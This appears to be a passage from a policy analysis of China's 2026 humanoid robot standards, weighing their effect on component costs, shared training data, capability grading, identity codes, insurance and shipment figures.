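The latest of these prices dates from August, so compliance with the November standards cannot explain any of the fall. Redesigns in anticipation of the standards might explain a little of it, but several other causes are better documented.

Growth is the most obvious one. Unitree's cumulative shipments grew about elevenfold during 2025, or three and a half doublings, compared with the three doublings gained by merging eight designs in the worked example. Unitree did this largely with its own parts. According to China Daily, it says it develops and makes more than 90% of its core components, including motors, reducers and lidar sensors. A firm like that has few outside suppliers competing for its orders, so it gains less from a common interface. Leju is also scaling up. The Foshan factory it built with a partner can make more than 10,000 robots a year, according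 to China Daily.

Other industries have helped. MERICS notes that GAC's GoMate humanoid uses batteries derived from electric vehicles, and that lidar and cameras developed for self-driving cars also work in robots. Car makers such as BYD and Xpeng now want to apply their experience with mass production to humanoids, according to Alcolea (2026), in *Los rivales chinos de Tesla encuentran una nueva motivación*. Even robot vacuum cleaners have played a part: Dong credits their large production runs for a 70% fall over two years in the price of basic industrial depth cameras. Other parts got cheaper within a single year:

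- Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, fell from 20,000–30,000 yuan to 5,000–8,000.
- Battery packs fell by about 25%.
- Frameless motors, planetary gears and precision structural parts each fell by more than 10%, according to Liu Yulong of the robot maker Zhishen.

Joint costs fell more slowly. Dong said Quanzhibo's overall costs were 10–15% lower than a year earlier. The company had combined the motor, gearing, sensor and drive electronics more tightly, which removed connectors and assembly work, and had moved to large-scale standardized production. It had also raised the share of core parts passing inspection from about 85% to over 98%. If every rejected part is a total loss, that improvement alone would cut the cost of a good part by about 13%, roughly the whole saving.

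Dong's deeper explanation is the best evidence for the committee's argument. The industry has been converging on rotary joints and a few mainstream layouts, which lets Quanzhibo reuse parts and spread the cost of its moulds, so common designs do seem to make joints cheaper. But this convergence came from firms copying what worked, months before SJ/T 12356 existed. A formal standard may speed up the convergence or extend it to connectors, and only the additional savings from that would be due to the standard.

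Competition has also lowered prices, sometimes at the expense of profit. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that a price war had halved the cost of dexterous hands by July, although prices for high-precision parts held up. The hand standard took effect more than four months later.

Unitree cited fiercer competition as one reason its revenue grew more slowly in the first half of 2026, 香港中通社 reports. Its gross margin fell by 4.2 percentage points to 56%, according to 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026). If a G1 still cost the same to build, cutting its price from 99,000 to 85,000 yuan would reduce a 60% margin to about 53%. The company-wide margin covers many other products, but its fall suggests that much of this year's price cut came out of profit rather than from cheaper production.

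The engineering savings that the committee promised would appear in research spending, where firms count most development work, rather than in gross margin. There is no sign of them in the research figures yet. Unitree's research spending rose by 152% in the first half of 2026. UBTECH's fell from 35% to 24% of revenue, mostly because its revenue doubled. Both firms are also paying for AI models and new products, so a saving on joint design would be hard to spot in these totals. It would be easier to see at a small maker that buys its joints, if that maker could release its next robot without paying a supplier to redesign them.

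## Can standards speed up the development of capable robots?

Common rules for training data can probably save robot developers some time, because they make recordings from different machines easier to combine. But experiments suggest that transferring a skill to a robot with a different body still takes a lot of work, and Chinese firms have commercial reasons to keep their best data to themselves. The November standards on training and grading are only weeks old, and nobody has yet shown that they have made any robot improve faster.

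### Why is data the bottleneck?

Developers teach many robots by example. An operator steers the robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records camera images, joint positions and motor commands. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements, then learns which commands tend to follow each camera view.

Robot developers have to produce almost all of their training data themselves, because no existing store of joint angles and grip forces compares to the internet text that chatbot developers could start with. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote with Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), cites an estimate of how much data is needed. It says a robot equivalent of ChatGPT would require about 21,200 robots to each record two useful hours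 a day for 300 days, or about 12.7 million hours in total. The world has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of high-quality recordings.

Recording data by remotely controlling robots costs about 275 yuan an hour at large scale, so recording the full amount needed would cost roughly 3.5 billion yuan. This estimate is based on a rule of thumb for language models and could be far off, but few robot makers could afford anything close to it alone, so pooling data is the obvious solution.

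A recording of a robot doing a task is specific to that robot's body. Suppose a long-armed robot picks up a cup. The same joint angles would put the hand of a robot with shorter arms in the wrong place, and a camera mounted lower would see the cup from another angle. Even if the hand reaches the right place, a different gripper might drop or crush the cup.

### What would firms do differently?

中金在线 summarises what each of the three standards covers. The table lists the changes and benefits one would expect if firms adopted the standards.

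| Standard | What it covers | What a firm would change | Where a benefit should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353, training grounds | Layout, equipment, data collection, networks and safety at sites where robots practise | Set up its site so that another site can repeat its recordings and trials | Cheaper, quicker construction, and results that hold up elsewhere |
| SJ/T 12354, training data | The life of a recording, from collection and labelling to quality checks, sharing and deletion | Label tasks and failures as others do, and keep a record of where the data came from | Fewer rejected recordings, and less new data for each robot |
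| SJ/T 12355, capability grading | Perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and collaboration and interaction, each relevant to a scale from L0 to L5 | Test against the shared scale and work on the weakest area | Earlier discovery of weaknesses, and fewer separate tests for each customer |

The data standard is meant to bring formats and labelling rules together "gradually", so it is unlikely to give firms a single file format straight away. Shanghai's AI industry association was already drafting a data-format standard in April 2025, after finding that existing datasets each suited one robot model and could not be combined, according to its drafting notes (2025).

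Some work is also duplicated within MIIT. According to CAICT, a separate MIIT committee for AI has produced YD/T 6771—2026, a standard on the quality of embodied AI datasets, and is working on a five-star rating for training grounds. A training centre may soon have to follow two sets of rules, which would use up some of the time that common rules should save.

### How far do common data formats help?

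Some of the best evidence comes from *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a general model from Alibaba's Qwen team for one- and two-armed robots that pick up and move objects. The researchers trained it on about 38,100 hours of open robot datasets, videos of people using their hands, and a much larger set of synthetic videos in which software had replaced the human hands with robot arms. They converted all the data into one layout, with a fixed place for each arm's joints, hand position and gripper.

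The team then trained the model further on simulated tasks with an AgileX robot and tested it on three other robots without giving it any examples from them. The team compared two ways of describing a movement, by joint angles and by the hand's motion relative to the camera.

| Simulated robot | Success with joint angles | Success with camera-based movements |
|---|---|---|
| AgileX, used in training | 62.6% | 60.8% |
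| ARX-X5 | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| UR5 | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Franka Panda | 1.8% | 5.9% |

On the three unfamiliar robots, the camera-based description raised average success from 14.5% to 23.9%. A leading American model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, averaged less than 10% with either description. The choice of description made the most difference on the UR5. Success was lower on robots less like the one used in training, and the Franka arm, which has an extra joint and a longer reach, still failed 94% of the time. The Qwen team designed this test itself, so results from an outside test would be more convincing.

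The team also tested the model on real robots. They gave it 6,000 recordings from an AgileX robot and only 130 from an ARX robot, then set the ARX four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it, including stacking blocks and putting paper balls in a bucket. The robot succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts. It succeeded in only three without the common layout, and in five without the common description of hand movements. The gap is wide, although 40 attempts is a small sample.

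This supports the committee's argument that common formats help. It also shows that a capable lab can manage without a national standard by converting other people's files. A standard would save each lab from repeating that conversion, a useful but modest benefit.

Labs can't so easily repair information that nobody recorded properly. In one open dataset, 81% of the recordings from one family of arms failed a check that commands come before the movements they cause, a fault that unsynchronised clocks or lost data can produce. The camera-based description also requires the camera's exact position. Rules on timing and calibration are therefore likely to be more useful than rules on file layout. Buyers already ask for some of this. In a list of datasets in demand from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, one entry for dexterous handling requires at least 30 frames a second and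 sensor clocks that agree to within 16 milliseconds.

Other research suggests that shared data has limits. The Open X-Embodiment project converted recordings from 22 robots to a common format. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a model trained on the mixture beat the original methods in four of five settings where data were scarce, but did not beat a specialised model where data were plentiful. Small firms would therefore gain more from pooling data than firms with large fleets, much as they would from common joints.

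Better models may also reduce the need for common formats. CrossFormer was trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including drones and four-legged robots, without anyone aligning the data by hand. It performed as well as models built for each robot, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), but that result covers familiar robots and does not show that the model could control a new one.

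Standardising the tool that records training data may work better than standardising the file format. Researchers at Tsinghua University collected over 10,000 hours of data in homes with handheld grippers whose cameras and fingers matched those on their robots. CAICT reports that a model trained on this data worked on different robots without further training and outperformed π0.5 at folding clothes, clearing tables and closing zips. If this result holds, a common mounting for robot hands could make data more reusable as well as making parts cheaper.

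The difficulties return, though, once a robot touches something. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command to move the hand slightly forward can produce a gentle push on one robot and excessive force on another. The paper also found that researchers had not yet made safe stopping and recovery a central goal of robot foundation models. A robot maker would still have to develop both for each new body.

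Most of this evidence comes from arms with simple grippers. Only 868 of the Qwen team's 38,100 hours, about 2%, came from humanoids and other mobile robots. Moving skills between dexterous hands and simpler grippers is especially hard, according to *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), so the benefits for humanoids with five-fingered hands could well be smaller.

### Do China's training centres share what they record?

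China has built data-collection centres faster than it has agreed on how to use the data. According to CAICT, it had more than 70 of these training centres in operation by the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. Most of the operating centres had been open for less than a year.

Local governments often help pay for robot training centres. In April 2025, Beijing's Shijingshan district supplied the premises and funding for a centre where over 100 humanoids practised jobs such as assembling parts, arranging bed sheets and picking tomatoes, according to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). By October the district had opened a centre of 10,000 square metres with 16 full-scale replicas of workplaces and homes, according to *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). If robots trained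 there improve, public funding will be part of the reason, whatever standard the centre follows.

CAICT expects the existing centres to record about ten million hours of data in 2026, at least ten times its figure for the world's stock of high-quality data. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless the centres fall well short of that output or much of what they record is not good enough to train on.

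CAICT concludes that a lot of collected data can't quickly become training data, although it gives no figure for the share that goes unused. Many data-collection centres record the same easy tasks, such as folding towels and tidying desks, with little variety in the objects or furniture. They also break tasks into different steps and disagree about what counts as a failure. Some leave training and validation to their customers, so they may not find out whether their recordings are useful.

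Standards could help with labelling and quality checks, but they can't make a training centre choose more varied tasks, and they give firms little reason to share data. According to CAICT, nearly every innovative firm in the field has its own data factory and treats its collection methods as a competitive advantage. CAICT helps write standards, and its co-author, Humanoid Robots (Shanghai), is the company behind a state-backed robot centre, so both have an interest in the matter. This makes their criticism of the training centres more persuasive than their call for more rules.

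The same Shanghai centre launched a data-sharing initiative for humanoid makers in 2024, with a target of training 1,000 robots by 2027 (Oitzman, 2024, *China launches data-sharing initiative for humanoid developers*). Two years later, the centre's operator said firms were still repeating each other's work. A shortage of technical rules may explain part of this, but firms' wish to stay ahead of rivals probably explains more.

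Firms do share some data. The Qwen team used 2,400 hours of data that AgiBot had released and about 500 hours from Galaxea, and the retailer JD.com released 1,680 hours of first-person video in April 2026. Data exchanges have also started to sell recordings. Buyers often can't judge a dataset before paying for it, so a trusted quality standard might increase these sales even if firms never give away their best data.

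A common format will also matter less to companies that rely on other methods. MERICS found that AgiBot builds sites to record real robots, while Galbot prefers synthetic data and Unitree trains complex movements in simulation. A single company can also get good results by training on a large amount of data. According to CAICT, the American firm Generalist AI reports a 99% average success rate on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones after training on more than 500,000 hours of real data.

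### Is touch waiting for a standard?

Peng Zhihui of AgiBot argued for standards at the February meeting. AgiBot had analysed industrial tasks that people do well and traditional automation does badly, and found that nearly 80% depended heavily on touch. Peng blamed the bottleneck in these tasks on the lack of "standardized technological pathways" for touch sensors, Xinhua reported.

In the Qwen team's trials on real robots, the three models each tried ten times to insert a screw, and none succeeded. The models relied mainly on camera images and the positions of the arms, so they may have lacked the information a person gets through the fingertips. Incompatible sensors can't explain the failures, because every attempt took place on the same type of robot.

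Peng's explanation is more doubtful, because engineers do not yet agree on how a robot should sense touch. Daimon Robotics, which helped draft the national perception standard, makes vision-based touch sensors, Gasgoo reports. These use a small camera to record how a soft surface deforms. PaXini is known for sensors that detect changes in a magnetic field. The two types of sensor produce different kinds of data, and it is too early to know which will last longer, cost less or work better on a crowded assembly line.

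Even identical sensors can give different readings. Domae and colleagues note that a touch signal depends on where the sensor sits and how it measures, so the same number may mean a light brush on one robot hand and a firm grip on another. A standard could require makers to report force in the same units, calibrate sensors in the same way and state where they are placed. Makers could still choose different sensors, whereas requiring a single one would risk fixing a design too early.

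One way to test Peng's explanation is to look at firms that control their own hardware, since they can use the same sensor everywhere without waiting for other firms. PaXini is close to this, since it also makes data gloves and runs a 12,000-square-metre data factory in Tianjin. If robots trained on its data soon become much better at touch-heavy work, lack of agreement between firms was probably a large part of the problem. If they don't, the sensors or the learning methods are probably still immature. The second explanation looks more likely for now, though the lack of a calibration standard could be making the problem somewhat worse.

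### Can a grade measure progress?

SJ/T 12355 is at least the third Chinese attempt to grade humanoids in about two years. A team led by the Shanghai centre had published four technical levels and five intelligence levels by October 2024, according to Oitzman. In May 2025, the Chinese Institute of Electronics released a scheme with four dimensions and five levels, as reported in China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). SJ/T 12355 also has four dimensions, and the committee's secretary-general works at the institute, so it may well build on that scheme.

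A single scale would help buyers, who now have to compare makers' own claims. Brokers expect firms with repeatable test records and examples of real use to get onto purchasing lists more easily, according to 中财网's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026). Grades could also help developers if a poor score in one area reveals a weakness that a polished demonstration would hide.

The same commercial reward encourages firms to train for the test. The Qwen team's comparisons show how misleading the results can be. On the easy version of a standard simulated test, the StarVLA model scored 85.7%, slightly ahead of π0.5 at 82.7%. The team then trained both models only on tidy scenes and tested them with random backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table heights. StarVLA scored 10.6% and π0.5 scored 47.9%. A buyer who relied on the first test would have picked the model that performed far worse when conditions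 changed.

The levels used for self-driving cars are another reason for caution. SAE International, an engineering body, published its scale from 0 to 5 in 2014, and the US road safety regulator adopted it in 2016 in place of its own. The scale gave lawmakers and carmakers common terms for who is responsible for driving, but it did not measure how well a car drives. A car that drives itself only in slow motorway traffic can be Level 3 if it lets the driver look away, while one that steers through a busy city under constant supervision is Level 2.

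People nevertheless treat the SAE levels as a ranking. Carmakers began to advertise "Level 2+", which is not on the SAE scale. Audi presented its A8 in 2017 as the first production car with a Level 3 system, then abandoned the feature in 2020 without offering it to customers. Carmakers assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and don't have to pass a test. The levels made regulation easier to discuss, but there is little sign that they sped up the development of self-driving cars.

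China's scale for humanoids is more ambitious because it covers performance. That could make it more informative, but it also makes it easier to game if firms know the tasks in advance. Testers could make gaming harder by keeping some tasks secret and changing the objects and rooms each time. They could also report how much help the robot needed. Domae and colleagues argue that a success rate means little without details such as how much new data the developers collected and how often a person had to step in. For a factory manager, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time after a day's preparation may be a better purchase than one that reaches 95% after three months.

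### What would a real speed-up look like?

Shorter development cycles would be better evidence that the standards were speeding up the development of capable robots than more robot models or higher grades, neither of which would be enough. The robots would also have to be improving, because a firm under competitive pressure might release a new humanoid every six months instead of every twelve and leave the hardest problems for the next version.

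The amount of new data needed to teach an old skill to a new robot is a more direct measure. If a maker needed 1,000 recordings in 2026 and only 200 in 2028 to reach the same success rate, development would have become easier, and SJ/T 12354 could plausibly explain why. Results on unfamiliar tasks matter too, but they were already improving before the standard existed, so a rise after November would be expected even without it. In a simulated kitchen, the Qwen team's model completed 14.9% of long tasks that were not in its training, compared with 5.4% for the best earlier model.

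To separate the standard's effect from general progress in AI, a lab could train the same model twice on equal hours of recordings of the same tasks, once with data that meets SJ/T 12354 and once with ordinary data. It could then test both versions on a robot not used in either dataset. The experiment would cost far less than another training centre, and 中金在线 reports that the committee has promised to evaluate the effects of its standards.

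## Will standards lead to sales on a large scale?

Standards could eventually help makers sell humanoids for paid work by giving cautious buyers and insurers something to check the robots against. But shipments grew about four- or fivefold in the year to mid-2026 without them, and many of those robots went to laboratories and shows. Factories are hesitant to buy humanoids mainly because the robots are not yet productive enough, which standards can help measure but cannot fix.

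### How could a standard persuade someone to buy?

Suppose a battery factory wants ten humanoids to plug in test cables. Without a standard, its managers have to invent their own tests, compare brochures that report different measurements, and take the blame if the robots disappoint. A standard lets them put a minimum grade and a joint test in the tender and reject any robot that falls short. State-owned buyers might value this most, since their managers may have to justify a purchase years later.

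Safety tests matter most where people and robots work in the same area. A factory that has to fence off a humanoid loses much of the reason for buying a human-shaped machine, because an ordinary robot arm behind the same fence is often cheaper and faster. The factory might remove the fence if an accepted test showed that the robot stops before it hurts anyone. But the mandatory safety standards for humanoids were only planned in early December, so no robot can have passed a test against them.

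Buyers also worry about accidents. 中国青年报's *智能机器人“上岗” 风险该由谁来担* (2026) describes them as afraid to use the robots and worried about breaking them and being unable to pay for the damage. Insurance can cover the cost, and an identity code can help establish which company made the robot and what has happened to it since.

### What does the identity code do?

In June 2026, MIIT's committee launched a platform in Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area for tracking humanoids from development and manufacture to repair and recycling. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the layout of the 29-character code:

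| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Model |
| 13–29 | The individual robot |

After an accident, an investigator could use the code to find the maker and, if the records are complete, the repair history. To determine fault, the investigator would also need the robot's own logs, which might show that an operator had overridden a speed limit or that a software update had changed how the robot walked. Codes are probably more useful for comparing models across many accidents. If one model made up a tenth of the robots in use but half of the accidents, insurers and regulators could spot it.

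The platform is running, but the "ID cards" meant to go with the codes are still planned, according to Beijing Daily. The coding rules may also change, because the draft guide from August still proposed standardizing them, along with the definition of identifiers and the way to identify a robot, Xinhua reports.

By early June the platform had assigned 28,000 codes, nearly as many as the number of humanoids that research firms estimate China had shipped by then, although some codes may belong to robots still in a warehouse. That coverage is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't show that the codes have increased sales, because makers have mostly registered robots they were going to sell anyway.

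### Do insurers use the standards?

Chinese insurers were selling cover for embodied robots before the February plan. In November 2025, the Suzhou branch of the state-owned insurer PICC issued a liability policy worth up to 1 million yuan for accidents involving delivery robots, according to Zhang Xinyue (2025). A PICC policy in Hangzhou covers falls, electrical faults, cyberattacks and injury to other people, according to EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). One person quoted there argued that companies may hesitate to use a robot they own because it is so expensive, and that insurance can significantly increase use. In May 2026, PICC and the robot maker Leju issued Shenzhen's first comprehensive policy for an embodied AI robot, according to *Insurance-backed support for robotics, innovation and global expansion launched* (Song, 2026).

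Insurers find it hard to price cover for humanoids. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) lists three reasons: the technology changes quickly, there are few past claims, and fault is hard to establish. Common tests and identity codes could help with all three, but they would not necessarily make insurance cheaper. Zhang Xinyue quotes a complaint that pricing models give too little weight to how often a robot is used, which keeps premiums artificially low. If so, better data would raise the premium for a robot that works two shifts a day, the kind of use the government wants to encourage.

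Two insurance contracts show how much standards matter in practice. The older is 中国太平洋财产保险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2025), which the insurer China Pacific wrote for customers in Ningbo. It covers damage to the robot but excludes injuries and the owner's liability to others, so it wouldn't reassure a factory worried about its workers. The contract doesn't name any humanoid standard, but it defines a "defect" as materials, equipment or workmanship below the standards set by the state or an industry association, and the owner has to submit a product test report when making a claim. A new joint standard could therefore change what counts as a defect without anyone rewriting the contract.

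In August 2026, the online insurer ZhongAn registered the other contract, *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）*, which also covers only damage to the robot. ZhongAn insures robots that meet the recognition criteria of national or provincial authorities, and requires customers to follow "national standards" such as a guideline on AI ethics and safety. It can raise the premium or cancel the policy if customers neglect their safety duties. The contract doesn't mention any humanoid standard either, but "national standards" might include the six that take effect in April 2027. Those standards would then have some force even though they are voluntary, unless a court decided that they apply to makers and not to owners.

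A standard could spread much faster through model clauses, which the insurance industry writes for insurers to copy. The Insurance Association of China said in March that it would promote model clauses for humanoids, according to Asia Insurance Review's *China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance* (2026). It approved five sets in November, but 金融界 names only two, which cover connected electric cars and term life insurance. Since 1 November, property insurers have in principle had to use model clauses where they exist, or explain in their actuarial report why they don't, according to 北京商报's *智能网联新能源车险示范条款“过审”* (2026). If the association cites a safety standard in a model clause for humanoids, most new policies could soon include it.

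The most direct evidence that the new standards affect sales would be a tender, safety certificate or insurance policy that cites one of them, such as SJ/T 12355 on grading. Neither of these contracts does, but both were written before the November standards came out, so tenders and certificates issued in 2027 will be a fairer test.

### How many humanoids are being sold?

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

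| Who counted | What they counted | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | About 19,100 | 272% |
| Counterpoint | Worldwide | Over 22,000 | Close to 300% |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 | Not given |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | Over 40,000 | Not given |

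The first figure comes from *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (Chi and Zhang, 2026). IDC's figure comes from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The highest figure comes from *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the other two.

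The three research firms' estimates are probably closer to the truth. AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If China shipped 40,000, other companies must have shipped more than 30,000. Unitree could account for about 7,000 of those, since ChinaTechNews puts AgiBot and Unitree together at about three-quarters of the market. UBTECH, one of the next largest, planned to make only 5,000 all year, according to Robotics and Automation News. That leaves over 20,000 robots without an obvious maker, unless the committee counted small educational robots or other machines that the research firms left out.

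The growth rates suggest that shipment figures depend on how each research firm defines a humanoid. They imply that all three firms counted around 5,000 shipments in the first half of 2025, and that IDC, which has the highest figure for 2026, had the lowest for 2025. The counts have diverged as cheaper and more varied robots have come onto the market. Even China Pacific's insurance contract defines humanoids to include wheeled robots and robots with only an upper body.

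China's share also depends on the definition. TechNode reports 77.9% of IDC's total, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports 95% from the same data. The lower figure may refer to robots delivered in China and the higher one to robots made by Chinese firms. Smart Analytics Global found a similar gap between the share of robots made by Chinese firms (more than 97%) and the share bought by Chinese customers (more than 85%).

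Counterpoint estimated that 16,000 humanoid robots were sold worldwide in 2025, more than 80% of them by Chinese firms (Chan, 2026, *China powers the humanoid robot revolution*). That is at least 12,800, the same as MERICS's figure for Chinese production. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives 14,400 for China, and the Chinese press often uses 17,000. Counterpoint gave Unitree 26.5% of the market, or about 4,200 robots, but Unitree's accounts show that it shipped more than 5,500. Counterpoint may have counted robots only once customers had installed them, which would leave out those still on their way in December. A range of 13,000–17,000 for China in 2025 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

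Output can't keep growing at this rate for long, and at AgiBot it may already have slowed. The company built about 5,000 humanoids in the first quarter and another 10,000 by September. That second batch works out to 1,700–2,000 a month, hardly faster than in the first quarter. IDC now expects more than 750,000 shipments worldwide in 2030. If 2026 ends at about 50,000, shipments would have to double every year to reach that level.

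### Who is buying them?

The committee that reported the 40,000 shipments cited them as evidence that humanoids had moved into routine use at scale. But a shipment shows only that a robot left the factory, and the customer base of China's best-documented humanoid maker suggests that humanoids had not reached that stage.

Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, becoming the first humanoid maker on China's domestic stock market. Its revenue rose 56% to 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, exceeding its total for 2025. According to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026), its robots are used mainly for commercial performances and research, and are not yet widely used in production work. The shares opened about 15% lower the day after the listing, after the founder, Wang Xingxing, said that humanoids could not be rolled out widely in factories for now. Wang had good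 reason to be upbeat that week, so his remark deserves more weight than most forecasts in this industry.

Unitree's heavy spending on research also suggests that the company doesn't think its customers are mainly waiting for common standards. It spent 19% of its revenue on research. Its research costs rose by 250% in the third quarter while profit fell by 17%, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) reports that most of the new money went on AI models, computing power, research staff and new products.

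Rental firms are another source of demand. Basic humanoids now cost little enough for event organisers to hire them for a few days, and Chan found that organisers in Macao use them as hosts or performers to attract attention, not to replace staff. One robot can work at dozens of events a year, so this market could become saturated fairly quickly. A customer who hires a robot to dance probably doesn't care about its intelligence grade either, though a safety certificate might matter if children will be nearby.

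Some robots already do paid work. Galbot says its robots sort medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies across more than ten cities, Xinhua reports. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, nearly double its total for 2025, and its customers include hotels, entertainment venues, factories and warehouses. AgiBot broadcast its robots working for eight hours on the production line of a tablet computer factory in Nanchang. It planned to deploy 100 of its G2 humanoids by the third quarter, according to 经济参考报's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026). That is only about 1% of the number of robots it shipped in the first half of the year.

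An eight-hour broadcast is good evidence that the robots can last a shift, but not that they can do as much as a person. The closest thing to a comparison is still an estimate by UBTECH's founder that humanoids were half as efficient as people in Chinese factories. UBTECH has robots in several large manufacturers' plants, where it is mainly testing how stable they are, how well they cooperate and how efficiently they complete tasks. It plans to build 10,000 humanoids in 2027, but a production plan isn't evidence of customer orders.

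Gao Yang, a robotics professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Chan that buyers need "a clear, high-value task" before better technology or lower costs will make a difference. Gao expects factories and warehouses to come first because they are more predictable than homes. Counterpoint, which is more optimistic, expects logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of annual deployments by 2027, but the mix of buyers would have to change very quickly for that to happen.

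### How much of the demand comes from the state?

The June programme from MIIT and the state-assets regulator could increase sales far more in the short run than any standard. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) says the programme aims to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of the year, but the official notice calls only for the capacity to deploy that many. The notice also requires each of ten provinces and large cities to find at least 20 real workplaces for the robots, and each participating central state-owned firm to find at least ten.

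Those quotas may not add up to 10,000 robots. The sample entry in the programme's planning form is for ten robots in one workplace. At that rate, the ten regions would need only 2,000 robots to meet their minimum, and 80 central firms would have to take part to account for the other 8,000. The form also covers four-legged robots, so the final total could include many robots that are not humanoid.

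The sample entry illustrates what a factory would need. The robot plugs in high-voltage cables to test battery packs, a job that exposes workers to electric sparks. Each attempt must take no more than 15 seconds, and at least 99% must succeed. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 1,920 attempts and up to 19 failures. If a person has to deal with each failure, the factory still needs someone near the cables. The form requires measurable targets, but the sample doesn't cite a standard, so each buyer can choose its own.

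The programme encourages pay-per-use and leasing so that customers don't have to buy a robot outright, Xinhua reports. It also promotes insurance and better management of robots' identity records. Provinces and central firms can use special funds and awards to support both the use of robots and the writing of standards, and MIIT promises successful firms favourable treatment in standards work. This makes it hard to tell whether a maker sells more robots because it meets a standard, or has more say in the standard because it has sold more robots.

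China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the programme as a state-led way to scale up the industry, not just another demonstration. That seems right, given the quotas. Wei Kai, who heads AI research at the government institute CAICT, expects the programme to generate orders for robots and parts quickly.

State money was already supporting sales before June, partly through training centres that local governments help fund. If each of the 70 or so centres had about 100 humanoids, as Shijingshan's did when it started, they would hold some 7,000 robots, or roughly a fifth of what Chinese firms had shipped since the start of 2025. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that a noticeable share of the market depends on public budgets. Repeat orders from private factories would be much better evidence of whether the robots are worth their price.

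### What became of the bubble warning?

On 27 November 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that a bubble might be forming in humanoid robots. More than 150 companies were making very similar models, and spokeswoman Li Chao said the country had to stop these from flooding the market and crowding out real research, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). The agency still supported the industry, and Li promised faster research, more test sites, and rules for how companies enter and leave the market.

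Investors are still betting on factory work that the robots can't yet do widely. Unitree sold its shares at 150.8 yuan in August, and by 28 October they were worth 695.9 yuan. That valued the company at about 281 billion yuan, or about 120 times its revenue over the previous year. Xinhua reports that another 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong in August.

The official figures don't show a shake-out yet. Xinhua still counted more than 140 humanoid makers in August, although it may have been repeating the ministry's figure from January. Sales may be growing more concentrated. AgiBot and Unitree had about three-quarters of the market in the first half of 2026, compared with 58% in 2025 by Counterpoint's count. But Omdia put their 2025 share above 70%, so some of the increase could come from comparing different counts.

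If the two leaders keep a share like that, well over a hundred other companies will have to share the remaining quarter of the market, or about 6,000 robots in the first half of 2026. That averages fewer than 50 robots each in six months, which is too few to support a factory. Many of these companies will probably have to merge or close once investors lose patience, whatever the committee publishes. Standards could even delay this by making it easier to build a humanoid from purchased parts. They would reduce the number of companies only if buyers began to use the tests to reject robots.

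## Does it help to set common rules before a market exists?

Early rules are usually worth having when they settle terms, tests and records, which are easy to revise. Rules that fix hardware designs are riskier, because few customers have used humanoids long enough to know what they need. China set its standard for electric-car plugs very early, and it worked well. Two of its wireless standards did badly, but mostly for reasons other than timing.

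### What does an early standard save?

Researchers call a standard "anticipatory" if it is written before the products have a market. *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy* (Yan and Li, 2018) cites earlier work that found such standards make markets more stable. Anticipatory standards can also spare firms the duplicated design work that the committee's secretary-general, Liang Liang, complained about in March.

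Suppliers may also invest sooner. A joint maker might hesitate to spend 20 million yuan on a production line for one customer, who could go bankrupt or change the design next year. The risk is smaller if other robot makers can use the same joint.

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, is a famous success. According to Marukawa's *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (2014), telecom authorities from 26 European countries decided to create it in 1982, ten years before the first network opened. By 2002, 75% of the world's second-generation mobile subscribers used it. The United States let its operators choose and ended up with several incompatible technologies. But Japan also picked a single national standard, and no foreign operator adopted it. GSM's designers also had the advantage of knowing what their product was for, since people were already making calls on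 older mobile networks, while humanoid makers are still looking for the jobs their robots will do.

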